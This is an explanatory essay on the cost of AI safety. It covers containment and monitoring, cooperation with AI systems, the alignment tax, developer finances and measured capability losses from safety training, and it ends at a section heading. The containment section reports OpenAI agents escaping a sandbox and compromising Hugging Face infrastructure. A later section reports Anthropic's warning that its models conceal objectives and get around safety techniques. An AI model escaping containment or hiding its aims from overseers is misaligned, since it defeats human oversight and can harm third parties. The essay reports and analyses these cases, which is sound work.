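# Containment, cooperation and the cost of AI safety: does safety spending trade off against capability?

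## What containment, cooperation and the cost of safety mean

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, devote money, computing power, staff and time to this work. People disagree about how much they devote to it and whether doing so makes their models less capable.

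An AI developer has a limited number of chips, a limited payroll and limited time each year, and must decide how much of each to devote to safety. Even a wealthy developer faces this choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, and will need still more computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering prospectus. While a chip is running a safety test, it cannot train the next model. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a working paper by its researchers that assumes resources used to move faster cannot also be used to make systems safer. A model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author, summarised in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, has the same structure. Each developer divides its spending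 between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines its standing against rivals. Both models assume that a dollar cannot serve both purposes, and much of the disagreement is about how often it can.

Training is the process of building a model. A program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, and later rounds of training shape how it behaves. One of those later rounds is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which makes outputs that score well more likely. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A developer pays for training roughly once per model and for inference at every use, so a safety measure built into training adds mostly to the upfront cost, while one that operates whenever the model runs adds to the cost of each use.

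### Containment and two kinds of cooperation

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or do, through isolated computers, restricted access, monitoring and the ability to stop it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) applied the word to a series of failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in the summer of 2026. In one of them, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Containment is attractive because it does not depend on the system being disposed to behave well. But much of the expense recurs, because the monitor has to run for as long as the system does.

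"Cooperation" is a less tidy word, because writers on AI safety use it for two arrangements that have little to do with each other.

Cooperation with AI systems means giving them reasons to behave well, such as pay, contracts, property or kept promises, instead of relying only on restraint. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes the most developed proposal, which would let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. A system might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. The hope is that a system with future trade to lose has less to gain from conflict. Lopez's *AI Legal Personhood* goes further by proposing that AI systems pay their own bills, carry their own liability insurance and be legally responsible for their own decisions. *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, from the AI Rights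 Institute, the advocacy group to which Lopez belongs, adds reputation to the list, since a system with a bad record could lose access to the computing it needs to keep running. Cooperation can be combined with containment, and the essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* treats control and rights as complements and recommends some of each.

An agreement between developers is a shared commitment or law under which rivals bear the same safety costs. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the need for such an agreement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would do better if all held back. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated framework to slow risky jumps in capability. According to Mowshowitz,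 Anthropic's prospectus shows the same attitude, since the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but regards its other proposals for pacing development as useless unless the whole industry adopts them.

Agreements between developers and cooperation with AI systems would affect the cost of safety differently. An agreement between developers does not make safety measures cheaper. A monitor uses as much computing under a treaty as without one, but the treaty removes the advantage of a rival who does not use a monitor. Cooperation with AI systems, if it worked, would make some of the monitoring unnecessary, but it would add spending on wages, computing and courts. Evidence that one arrangement saves money is therefore very weak evidence about the other.

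### The alignment tax

Most writing on the subject borrows the term "alignment tax" from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. In an August 2019 talk, Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do this and an AI that is competent. He called the gap the alignment tax: "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary lists the talk as the term's first attested use. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

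The meaning of "alignment tax" has since drifted. Some authors mean only the loss of ability on other tasks that safety training causes. Others, such as markovial in the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Alignment Tax*, include developer time and extra computing. It is clearer to use "alignment tax" for the loss of ability and "safety cost" for everything a developer gives up. The term's origin gives some support for this distinction. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that the overview applies the tax only to alignment, not to making systems competent or coping with their effects on the world. The expense of containing a model that may be misaligned therefore fits poorly under "alignment tax".

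The wiki entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. The tax is maximal when alignment destroys all performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no system. markovial expects the actual tax to fall in between. The tax can also be negative, when training a model to be safe makes it better at other things.

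Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists two ways to get developers to pay, persuading them individually and helping groups of them coordinate to pay together. The tax can be reduced by advancing the existing algorithms that are easier to align or by making the rest easier to align. Getting developers to pay is mostly a task for policy and reducing the tax is mostly a task for engineering, but the two interact because developers need much less persuasion to pay a small tax.

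In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring lost ability as extra computing. If an aligned model scores lower on a task than the unaligned version, it can use more computing at inference until it reaches the same score. If that takes T% more computing, the tax is T%. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike's second example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He gives its tax as 40%, but one of the four runs would have happened anyway, so the extra computing is really 30%. The conversion matters because it turns a benchmark score into an expense that can go in a budget.

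### Three ways to lose

A safe system can lose to its rivals because it performs worse, costs more or arrives later. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls the corresponding strengths performance-competitiveness, cost-competitiveness and date-competitiveness, and argues that their importance depends on the kind of contest. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive lead, the date matters far more than performance or cost, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price but 100 days late loses. If AI systems instead take over the economy gradually over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and small differences in price and quality add up.

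Leike divided the tax along similar lines, into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. He suggested that in an ordinary product market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch supplier easily. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He added that the products also differed in other ways, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it. He reported that turning GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions took about nine months at first, and about three once the data and code existed. The steps were collecting demonstrations, training on them, collecting human comparisons, reinforcement learning and evaluation. This kind of delay shrinks with practice,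 at least until models become capable enough to need different methods.

### A cost that changes with capability

People who talk about "solving" alignment are thinking of an expense that ends, while those who talk about a tax are thinking of one that continues. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles the two by treating the required spending as a function of capability. Let C be the total investment in a technology's capability so far, and S(C) the total investment in safety needed to keep it safe at that level, both in the same unit, such as dollars. The safety tax is the ratio S(C)/C.

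For a once-and-done problem, S stops rising after someone solves it. If $2 billion of research solves it permanently, the tax is 20% when $10 billion has been spent on capability and 2% when $100 billion has. For an ongoing problem, S keeps rising, so the tax may stay at 20% or grow. Computer security is an example, because each advance in the underlying systems creates new ways to attack them. Most real problems are a mix of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every transmission slightly less efficient.

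Cotton-Barratt thinks the difficulty of paying a safety tax depends most on how high it peaks, and then on how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and where the tax settles afterwards. A peak of 0.1% should cause little trouble, but one at which safety needs a thousand times the investment in capability would demand very serious coordination. The tax curve also depends on how much risk people will tolerate, so there is a different curve for each level of tolerance. For AI, these curves may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

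In a sequel, *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) guessed that the cost of safety for AI peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than humans at research and planning. Systems at about the human level have few ways to threaten everyone, and much of the safety theory should exist by the time much stronger systems arrive. In the middle period, AI may automate capability research sooner than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. He was not very confident of this guess, and it rests on assumptions that no one can yet test. But it implies that the cost of safety could be higher or lower for future models than for today's.

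Leike considered a related case in which AI systems do the safety research themselves. If each new generation of models needs safety research worth 1% of its development cost, and using only aligned systems for that research adds a 1,000% tax, the total is 11% of development cost. That is a lot, but a developer could conceivably pay it. If a single discovery would solve alignment permanently, the percentage hardly matters, and the question is whether humanity can raise the total amount in time.

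### The net cost

A figure for any single item says little until the others stand beside it. The full account is:

net safety cost = lost ability + running cost + cost of delay + diverted resources + lost sales − losses avoided − sales that only a safe product wins

Running cost covers the computing and staff needed to monitor and confine a model in use. Diverted resources are what the researchers and chips assigned to safety would have produced if they had worked on capability. The items overlap, so it is easy to count the same loss twice. If a developer pays for extra inference to restore lost ability, the customers it would have lost with the weaker model should not also be counted under lost sales.

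The entries before the first minus sign are also easier to see than the two after it. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that precautions often look worthwhile after something has gone wrong, but beforehand a company is more vividly aware of faster rivals and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary. Losses avoided are an expected value, the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by its size, and neither number appears in the company's accounts.

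The average cost of safety can differ greatly from its marginal cost. The average spreads the whole expense over everything a system does, while the marginal cost is what one more precaution or protected action adds. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* calculates that if a developer makes one action in a thousand a hundred times as expensive, because that action could be catastrophic, and leaves the rest alone, total cost rises by about 10%. The standard objection to a heavy safety tax is that rivals will undercut any developer who accepts it, but this objection depends on the tax falling on every action alike. Concentrating the tax, however, requires someone to identify the dangerous actions in advance.

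The private cost of safety is the cost to the developer, and the social cost is the cost to everyone, including the developer. As an invented example, suppose the five cost items total $800 million a year and the precautions bring in $400 million of profit from sales that depend on them. They also cut the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion from 4% to 1%, which is worth $300 million. The developer is $100 million worse off, so it has a reason to drop the precautions. But if the same accident would also do $40 billion of uncompensated damage to other people, the precautions save those people an expected $1.2 billion, and society comes out $1.1 billion ahead. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality. Sales complicate the comparison slightly, because a customer lost to a rival is a loss to the developer but mostly not to society. The economist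 Charles Jones, who has modelled how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, told Stanford GSB (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

One side argues that developers cannot sustain the cost of confining and monitoring advanced AI systems, because it grows with the systems' abilities while rivals who skip these measures gain an advantage. They think cooperation, either with the AI systems or between developers, would provide the same protection for less money. The other side argues that developers cannot sell a model without safety work, because customers and governments will not accept a system that nobody can rely on or stop. On this view, safety spending is part of the cost of making the product, and a developer who cut it would lose more than it saved.

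## The argument that safety measures are financially unsustainable

People who think developers cannot sustain the cost of containment rely on several claims, which they seldom set out together. In order, the argument runs:

1. Safety measures use resources that could earn revenue or improve models.
2. The cost of the measures grows at least as fast as the models' capability and use.
3. Rivals who skip the measures can undercut or overtake a developer who keeps them.
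4. Investors and lenders will not carry the difference.
5. Developers will therefore drop the measures.

The evidence for the opening claim is good. The rest of the list is much shakier.

### Safety work uses scarce resources

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models, using extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. The technology site eWeek, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), called this a "severe efficiency tax" and predicted that it would squeeze margins, raise barriers to entry and lengthen the wait between releases. eWeek slightly overstated the amount by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If every job on a cluster were monitored at that rate, monitoring would use a sixth of the machines (20 parts in 120), and it would use less if some jobs were not monitored.

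The computing that safety monitors use could be put to other uses. Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. A developer already buying at the short-term price has to pay that price for the computing its monitors use. Skilled staff could also do other work. Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

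Refuting this claim requires evidence that safety work runs on idle machines, or that it improves models or sales enough to offset its cost. Machines are unlikely to sit idle while developers pay a premium for computing. But some safety measures may well pay for themselves, so the claim establishes that safety work has a gross cost but doesn't settle the net cost.

### Whether the cost grows with capability

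OpenAI wrote in August, in a passage quoted by eWeek, that internal development and testing become riskier as models become more capable. Its researchers had been more specific in *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper about monitoring the reasoning models write before they answer. They called manual monitoring of agents "unlikely to scale" as the agents' actions become more complex and more people use them.

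Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus, the S-1. It said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In a November 2 amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules.

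These statements all concern risk and difficulty, and none includes a cost figure. The OpenAI researchers were writing about human reviewers, whose time is expensive, and saw promise in monitoring the models' written reasoning instead. Much of the system that OpenAI expanded in August is automatic.

The argument also has a gap, since rising safety costs become harder to bear only if they grow faster than revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose roughly twelvefold in the year to September 2026, from $1,382 million to $16,956 million. If its safety costs had also grown twelvefold, they would have taken the same share of revenue as before. A flat or falling ratio of safety spending to revenue over several generations of models would refute the argument. OpenAI's 20% is an estimate for one developer at one time, so it cannot settle whether the argument is right.

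### Rivals who skip the measures

Anthropic itself warned in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its gains in capability compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. A company that believes this probably has more to fear from delay than from the cost of running monitors.

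By June 2026, some business customers were already having second thoughts about their AI spending and looking into cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). One cheap alternative is an open-weight model, which customers can download and run themselves. Mills (2026) notes in an Axios article, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that some people regard open-weight models as safer, so a customer who switches to one has not necessarily chosen less safety.

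The clearest case of a customer lost over safety restrictions is the US government. Anthropic rejected a condition that its models be available for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Its total revenue still kept rising steeply. The government objected to limits on use, not to a higher price or a weaker model, so the case is weak evidence on whether a rival can win customers by skipping monitors.

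The claim would be false if customers stayed with the more careful developer even when a cheaper or stronger alternative was available. Recent evidence suggests that customers at least notice quality. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45% in three months, partly because its models compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while. He blames models that people disliked and a strong competitor, so the episode shows that a visible loss of quality can slow sales growth, but not that safety measures cause such a loss.

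### Whether investors will carry the cost

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that OpenAI would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers. The spokesperson linked the cost to internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August 2026, The Register doubted that OpenAI could keep absorbing the expense as a public company. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* similarly predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could consider Anthropic slow and too safe, and Anthropic's executives could face brutal earnings calls.

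The sums involved make such pressure likely. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and reasons that frontier developers must outpace their competitors to profit from it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants employees to focus on short-term revenue before its own share offering. This is evidence of commercial pressure, but the article does not show that the pressure reduces safety budgets.

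Anthropic's filings show what a developer tells investors about this conflict. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also competes in AI. A longer list does not mean a larger safety cost. Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow it down, but also that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate measures in place, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. It adds that a catastrophic accident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry.

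The State of AI argues that Anthropic once had little to lose by talking about existential risk, since this set it apart from its competitors, whereas a risk factor is a legal representation for which the company can be held liable. This is a fair reason to take these warnings seriously. But liability also encourages a company to list everything that might go wrong, so a risk factor shows that management considers a loss possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

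Anthropic's share sale is evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim that investors will not bear the cost of safety. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company explained that the law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its public purpose. The prospectus also disclosed that the company had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. Anthropic then sold the shares at $83, above its estimated range of $70 to $78, and they opened 34% higher, according to EconoTimes.

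Buyers may have expected enough growth to outweigh the cost of safety. They may also have doubted that Anthropic would give up much for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to do so in the filing. The sale is therefore evidence that investors don't generally refuse to accept safety spending, but it doesn't show how much they would accept.

Investors are already financing much larger shortfalls for other reasons. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's internal projections put its cumulative negative cash flow at about $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. These investors expect growth in return and may be less patient with spending that slows it. Still, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to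 build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

Unhappy shareholders also have limited power to cut the spending. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) explains that an agreement with state attorneys general obliges OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and investors can refuse to buy new ones or lend more. That would matter a good deal to Anthropic, given the size of its computing commitments.

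### Whether developers will drop the measures

Industry insiders told Mills that the race between developers may be incompatible with safety. Mills quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. He does not believe that anyone can scale AI safely, and wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to build better models. This is a stronger claim than saying developers can't afford safety, because on his view a developer could pay for every available measure and still not be safe. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, disagreed, saying that people can work out how to scale the models safely and that open models are one way to do it. Neither man estimated how much safety measures would cost.

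Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, came closer to making the argument. According to The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

The main evidence cited for this view is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this commitment with published goals on which the company grades itself. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* matches each loosening of the policy to a higher valuation. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month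 that it removed the pause commitment.

Anthropic made the promise when investors valued it at around $4 billion and withdrew it when it could raise more than seven times that amount in one round, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. A better one may be that, as the company grew, a pause would have meant losing more sales and more of its market position. If so, the problem is the incentive to keep going, which could be stronger for a richer developer.

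Developers have behaved differently as their share offerings approach. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, while Anthropic promised customers fewer interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported Anthropic's figures as 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Either Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards to please customers or it had become better at recognising harmless requests. Determining which would require knowing how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

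Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The prediction that developers will drop safety measures would be false if they kept expensive ones through a long period of losses and strong competition. Anthropic's delay is only modest evidence against it, because the company had just raised $81 billion.

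### When the cost becomes unaffordable

An example with invented figures helps show what "unsustainable" would require. Suppose a developer charges 100 for a quantity of output, and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of serving it. Gross margin is the share of the price left after paying the serving cost, including monitoring.

| Price | Serving cost | Monitoring | Margin without monitoring | Margin with monitoring | Break-even overhead |
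|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 8 | 60% | 52% | 150% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 10% | −8% | 11% |

The break-even overhead is the monitoring cost, as a share of the serving cost, at which the gross margin falls to zero. It equals the price minus the serving cost, divided by the serving cost. At a price of 100, monitoring could add 150% to a serving cost of 40 before eliminating the margin, but only about 11% to a serving cost of 90.

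Thin margins can therefore make even a modest, stable overhead unaffordable. Actual margins seem to lie between the two rows. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimated that OpenAI had $6 billion of revenue, $4 billion of inference costs and a gross margin of about 30% while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025. A 20% overhead on all that inference would have cost $0.8 billion and cut the margin to about 17%. This calculation is hypothetical, since OpenAI's 20% figure came later and the company linked it to internal research.

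Gross margin also has to pay for research, salaries and sales. If these took 55 of the 100 in the first row, the developer would earn 5 without monitoring and lose 3 with it. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million, after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of only about 8% of revenue. But developers choose much of their research spending, and SAN reports that Anthropic's takes up almost all its revenue. A developer in this position could pay for monitoring by training less, so its losses don't prove that it can't afford monitoring. Cheaper inference would also help. In June 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported a saving that would turn the 8% loss in the second row into a 46% margin if it applied to both serving and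 monitoring.

Safety costs can eliminate even a wide margin if they keep rising relative to other costs. If the overhead in the first row doubled with each generation of models, from 20% to 40%, 80% and 160%, the margin would fall from 52% to 44%, 28% and −4%. If the overhead stayed at 20%, the margin would stay at 52% however many customers the developer served.

Even a small, constant overhead for monitoring can become unaffordable if rivals without it drive down the price. A rival with the same serving cost of 40 and no monitor could charge 45 and still earn 5. The careful developer, with costs of 48, would lose 3 at that price. If every developer had the same overhead, none could charge less than 48 without a loss, and customers would pay for monitoring through the price.

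Each of these conditions calls for a different remedy. Lower serving costs or higher prices would widen thin margins. If safety's share of costs is rising, developers need cheaper ways to make models safe, which advocates of cooperation with AI systems hope to provide. Neither remedy would stop a rival from saving money by skipping safety measures altogether. Preventing that would require customers who insist on the measures or rules that bind every developer.

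## What safety training does to a model's abilities

Safety training has usually required little computing power, so the main concern is that it leaves the developer with a weaker model to sell. Researchers have measured this loss of ability, called the alignment tax, many times since 2021. Their results range from a model losing half its reasoning score to a modest gain, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in training data and method.

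### How one skill disturbs another

A language model uses the same billions of numbers, called weights, to solve an algebra problem, translate French and respond to someone planning a burglary. To teach it to refuse the burglar, a developer trains it on harmful requests. After each batch, a program shifts the weights slightly to make a good refusal more likely. Some of those weights also matter for algebra, so the shift can make the model worse at it. Since the batch contains no algebra, nothing corrects the damage, which can build up over many steps.

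Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derived a condition for when a training step does damage. Write g_s for the direction that most improves safety and g_r for the direction that most improves reasoning. Each is a list with one entry per weight. A safety step of size η then costs reasoning approximately

−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. As an invented example, take a model with two weights. Safety improves if the first weight rises by 3 and the second falls by 1, while reasoning improves if the second rises by 2. The inner product is 3×0 + (−1)×2 = −2, so the safety step harms reasoning. With a positive inner product the same step would improve both, which is one way that safety training can raise a test score.

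The overlap is probably far from total. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found localised components associated with refusal in particular model families. This fits the idea that later training changes a model's behaviour more readily than its knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is unaffected.

### Ways to limit the loss

One way to reduce the loss of abilities during reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model, so it limits the new behaviour as well as the forgetting.

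Developers can also mix ordinary text into the safety training, so that if one step damages the model's French, the model makes errors on that text and later steps correct them. Or they can keep a copy of the model from before the training and average the two models' weights, so that each weight ends up between its old and new values. Averaging has worked well in experiments.

Another approach is to change fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method called RPSA, which freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

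When the safety and reasoning directions conflict, Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning. In the two-weight example, the first weight still rises by 3 but the second doesn't change. The researchers prove that the remaining loss depends on the square of the step size, so small steps keep it small. However, the proof covers only the abilities that the reasoning data exercise. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach and treats safety as one more skill that a model has to learn without losing earlier ones.

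### The tax as an angle

Most researchers measure the alignment tax as the drop in a test score after safety training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tried to define a measure that a developer could calculate in advance.

At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of d numbers, which is a point in a space of d dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction v in this space, and that each skill i has a direction c_i along which performance rises fastest. Both have length one. The tax rate for a task is

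τ_i = ⟨v, c_i⟩²

which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Training can move the representation by at most a distance B, which stands for the penalty on drift. If α is the angle and ΔC the change in the skill, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

For example, suppose B is 10 and safety and mathematics partly conflict, with a cosine of −0.6. The tax rate for mathematics is then 0.36.

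| Change in mathematics | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −6 | 10.0 |
| −3 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 8.0 |
| +3 | 5.8 |

A developer who pursues safety alone gains 10 units of safety and loses 6 units of mathematics. Avoiding any loss in mathematics reduces the safety gain to 8, because B√(1−τ) = 10 × 0.8. If translation has a cosine of −0.1, its tax rate is 0.01, and protecting it alone would barely reduce the safety gain. These units are distances in the model's internal space, so someone would still have to convert them into test scores.

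The tax rate τ is a flawed measure of loss because squaring the cosine removes its sign. With a cosine of +0.6 the rate would again be 0.36, yet pursuing safety alone would raise mathematics by 6. A rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability only when the directions are opposed, a condition that Young's description omits. τ is better read as the degree of entanglement, with the sign checked separately.

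Young also splits the overall rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The term τ₀ comes from skills that overlap with safety because of what the tasks involve. R(d) arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features share some of the space. If m′ skills are unrelated to safety and their directions are random, R(d) is about m′/d. For example, if τ₀ is 0.20 and there are 400 unrelated skills, the total is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.225 with 16,000. Adding dimensions can never bring the total below 0.20, and if the number of unrelated skills grew in proportion to the dimensions, the total would not fall at all.

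Young's example of a lasting overlap is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. Advanced chemistry may be another, since useful and dangerous compounds depend on some of the same knowledge. A developer could test whether an overlap lasts by measuring each task's rate across models of several sizes. A rate that keeps falling as models grow would suggest crowding, while one that levels off would suggest a conflict in the task itself.

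Young reports no such test. The paper shows that earlier results fit the theory, including those of a method by Niu and colleagues that lowered scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by more on mathematics and coding. Young concedes that many other theories would fit these results too. The theory also describes small changes and average inputs, and Young expects that making a model safe against deliberate attack would reduce its abilities more.

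### Larger models gained from early alignment training

In the first measurements, the effect on ability depended on model size. Amanda Askell and colleagues reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that a prompt asking for good behaviour could make small models less capable, while its effects on large models were small and sometimes positive. Because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, this was only weak evidence about the effects of training.

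In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce such answers. The scores below are for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

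| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing ordinary text into the training recovered most of the lost performance, but raising the drift penalty to 100 times its usual strength on the smallest model did not. Ouyang and colleagues called the regressions minimal, which slightly understates them, since the DROP score still fell from 27.5 to 15.2 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

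People still preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a trained version with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. The final training used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment was a better investment than a bigger model, at least for what OpenAI's customers were doing. This is the best-known case of a method from alignment research improving a product. But the training rewarded helpfulness even when a request was harmful, and the resulting model would give tips on shoplifting. The result is therefore much better evidence about training models to do what users want than about training them to refuse.

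Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models to be harmless as well as helpful. Small models scored worse on a wide range of tests after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better than the same models without it when the prompt had no worked examples, and equally well when it did. The training also improved programming in models already trained specifically on code. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new, and warn that research on small models alone could mislead.

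These gains are real, but they are measured against a raw model that was not trained to follow instructions, so training in helpfulness may have raised the scores by more than training in harmlessness lowered them. Bai and colleagues did find a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained to judge answers mainly by one did much worse than chance at judging the other, though larger models handled both better.

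*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the remedies on a model with 3 billion weights. As training went on, the model's answers scored higher on predicted human preference, but its translation and reading got steadily worse. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA and imitating the original model all reduced the forgetting but lost some of the alignment. Simple averaging gave nearly the best trade-off throughout, and it beat mixing in old text on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old text as preference data. Lin and colleagues then improved on simple averaging by using different proportions in different layers, and extended the results to a model with 7 billion weights.

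### Reasoning models can lose more

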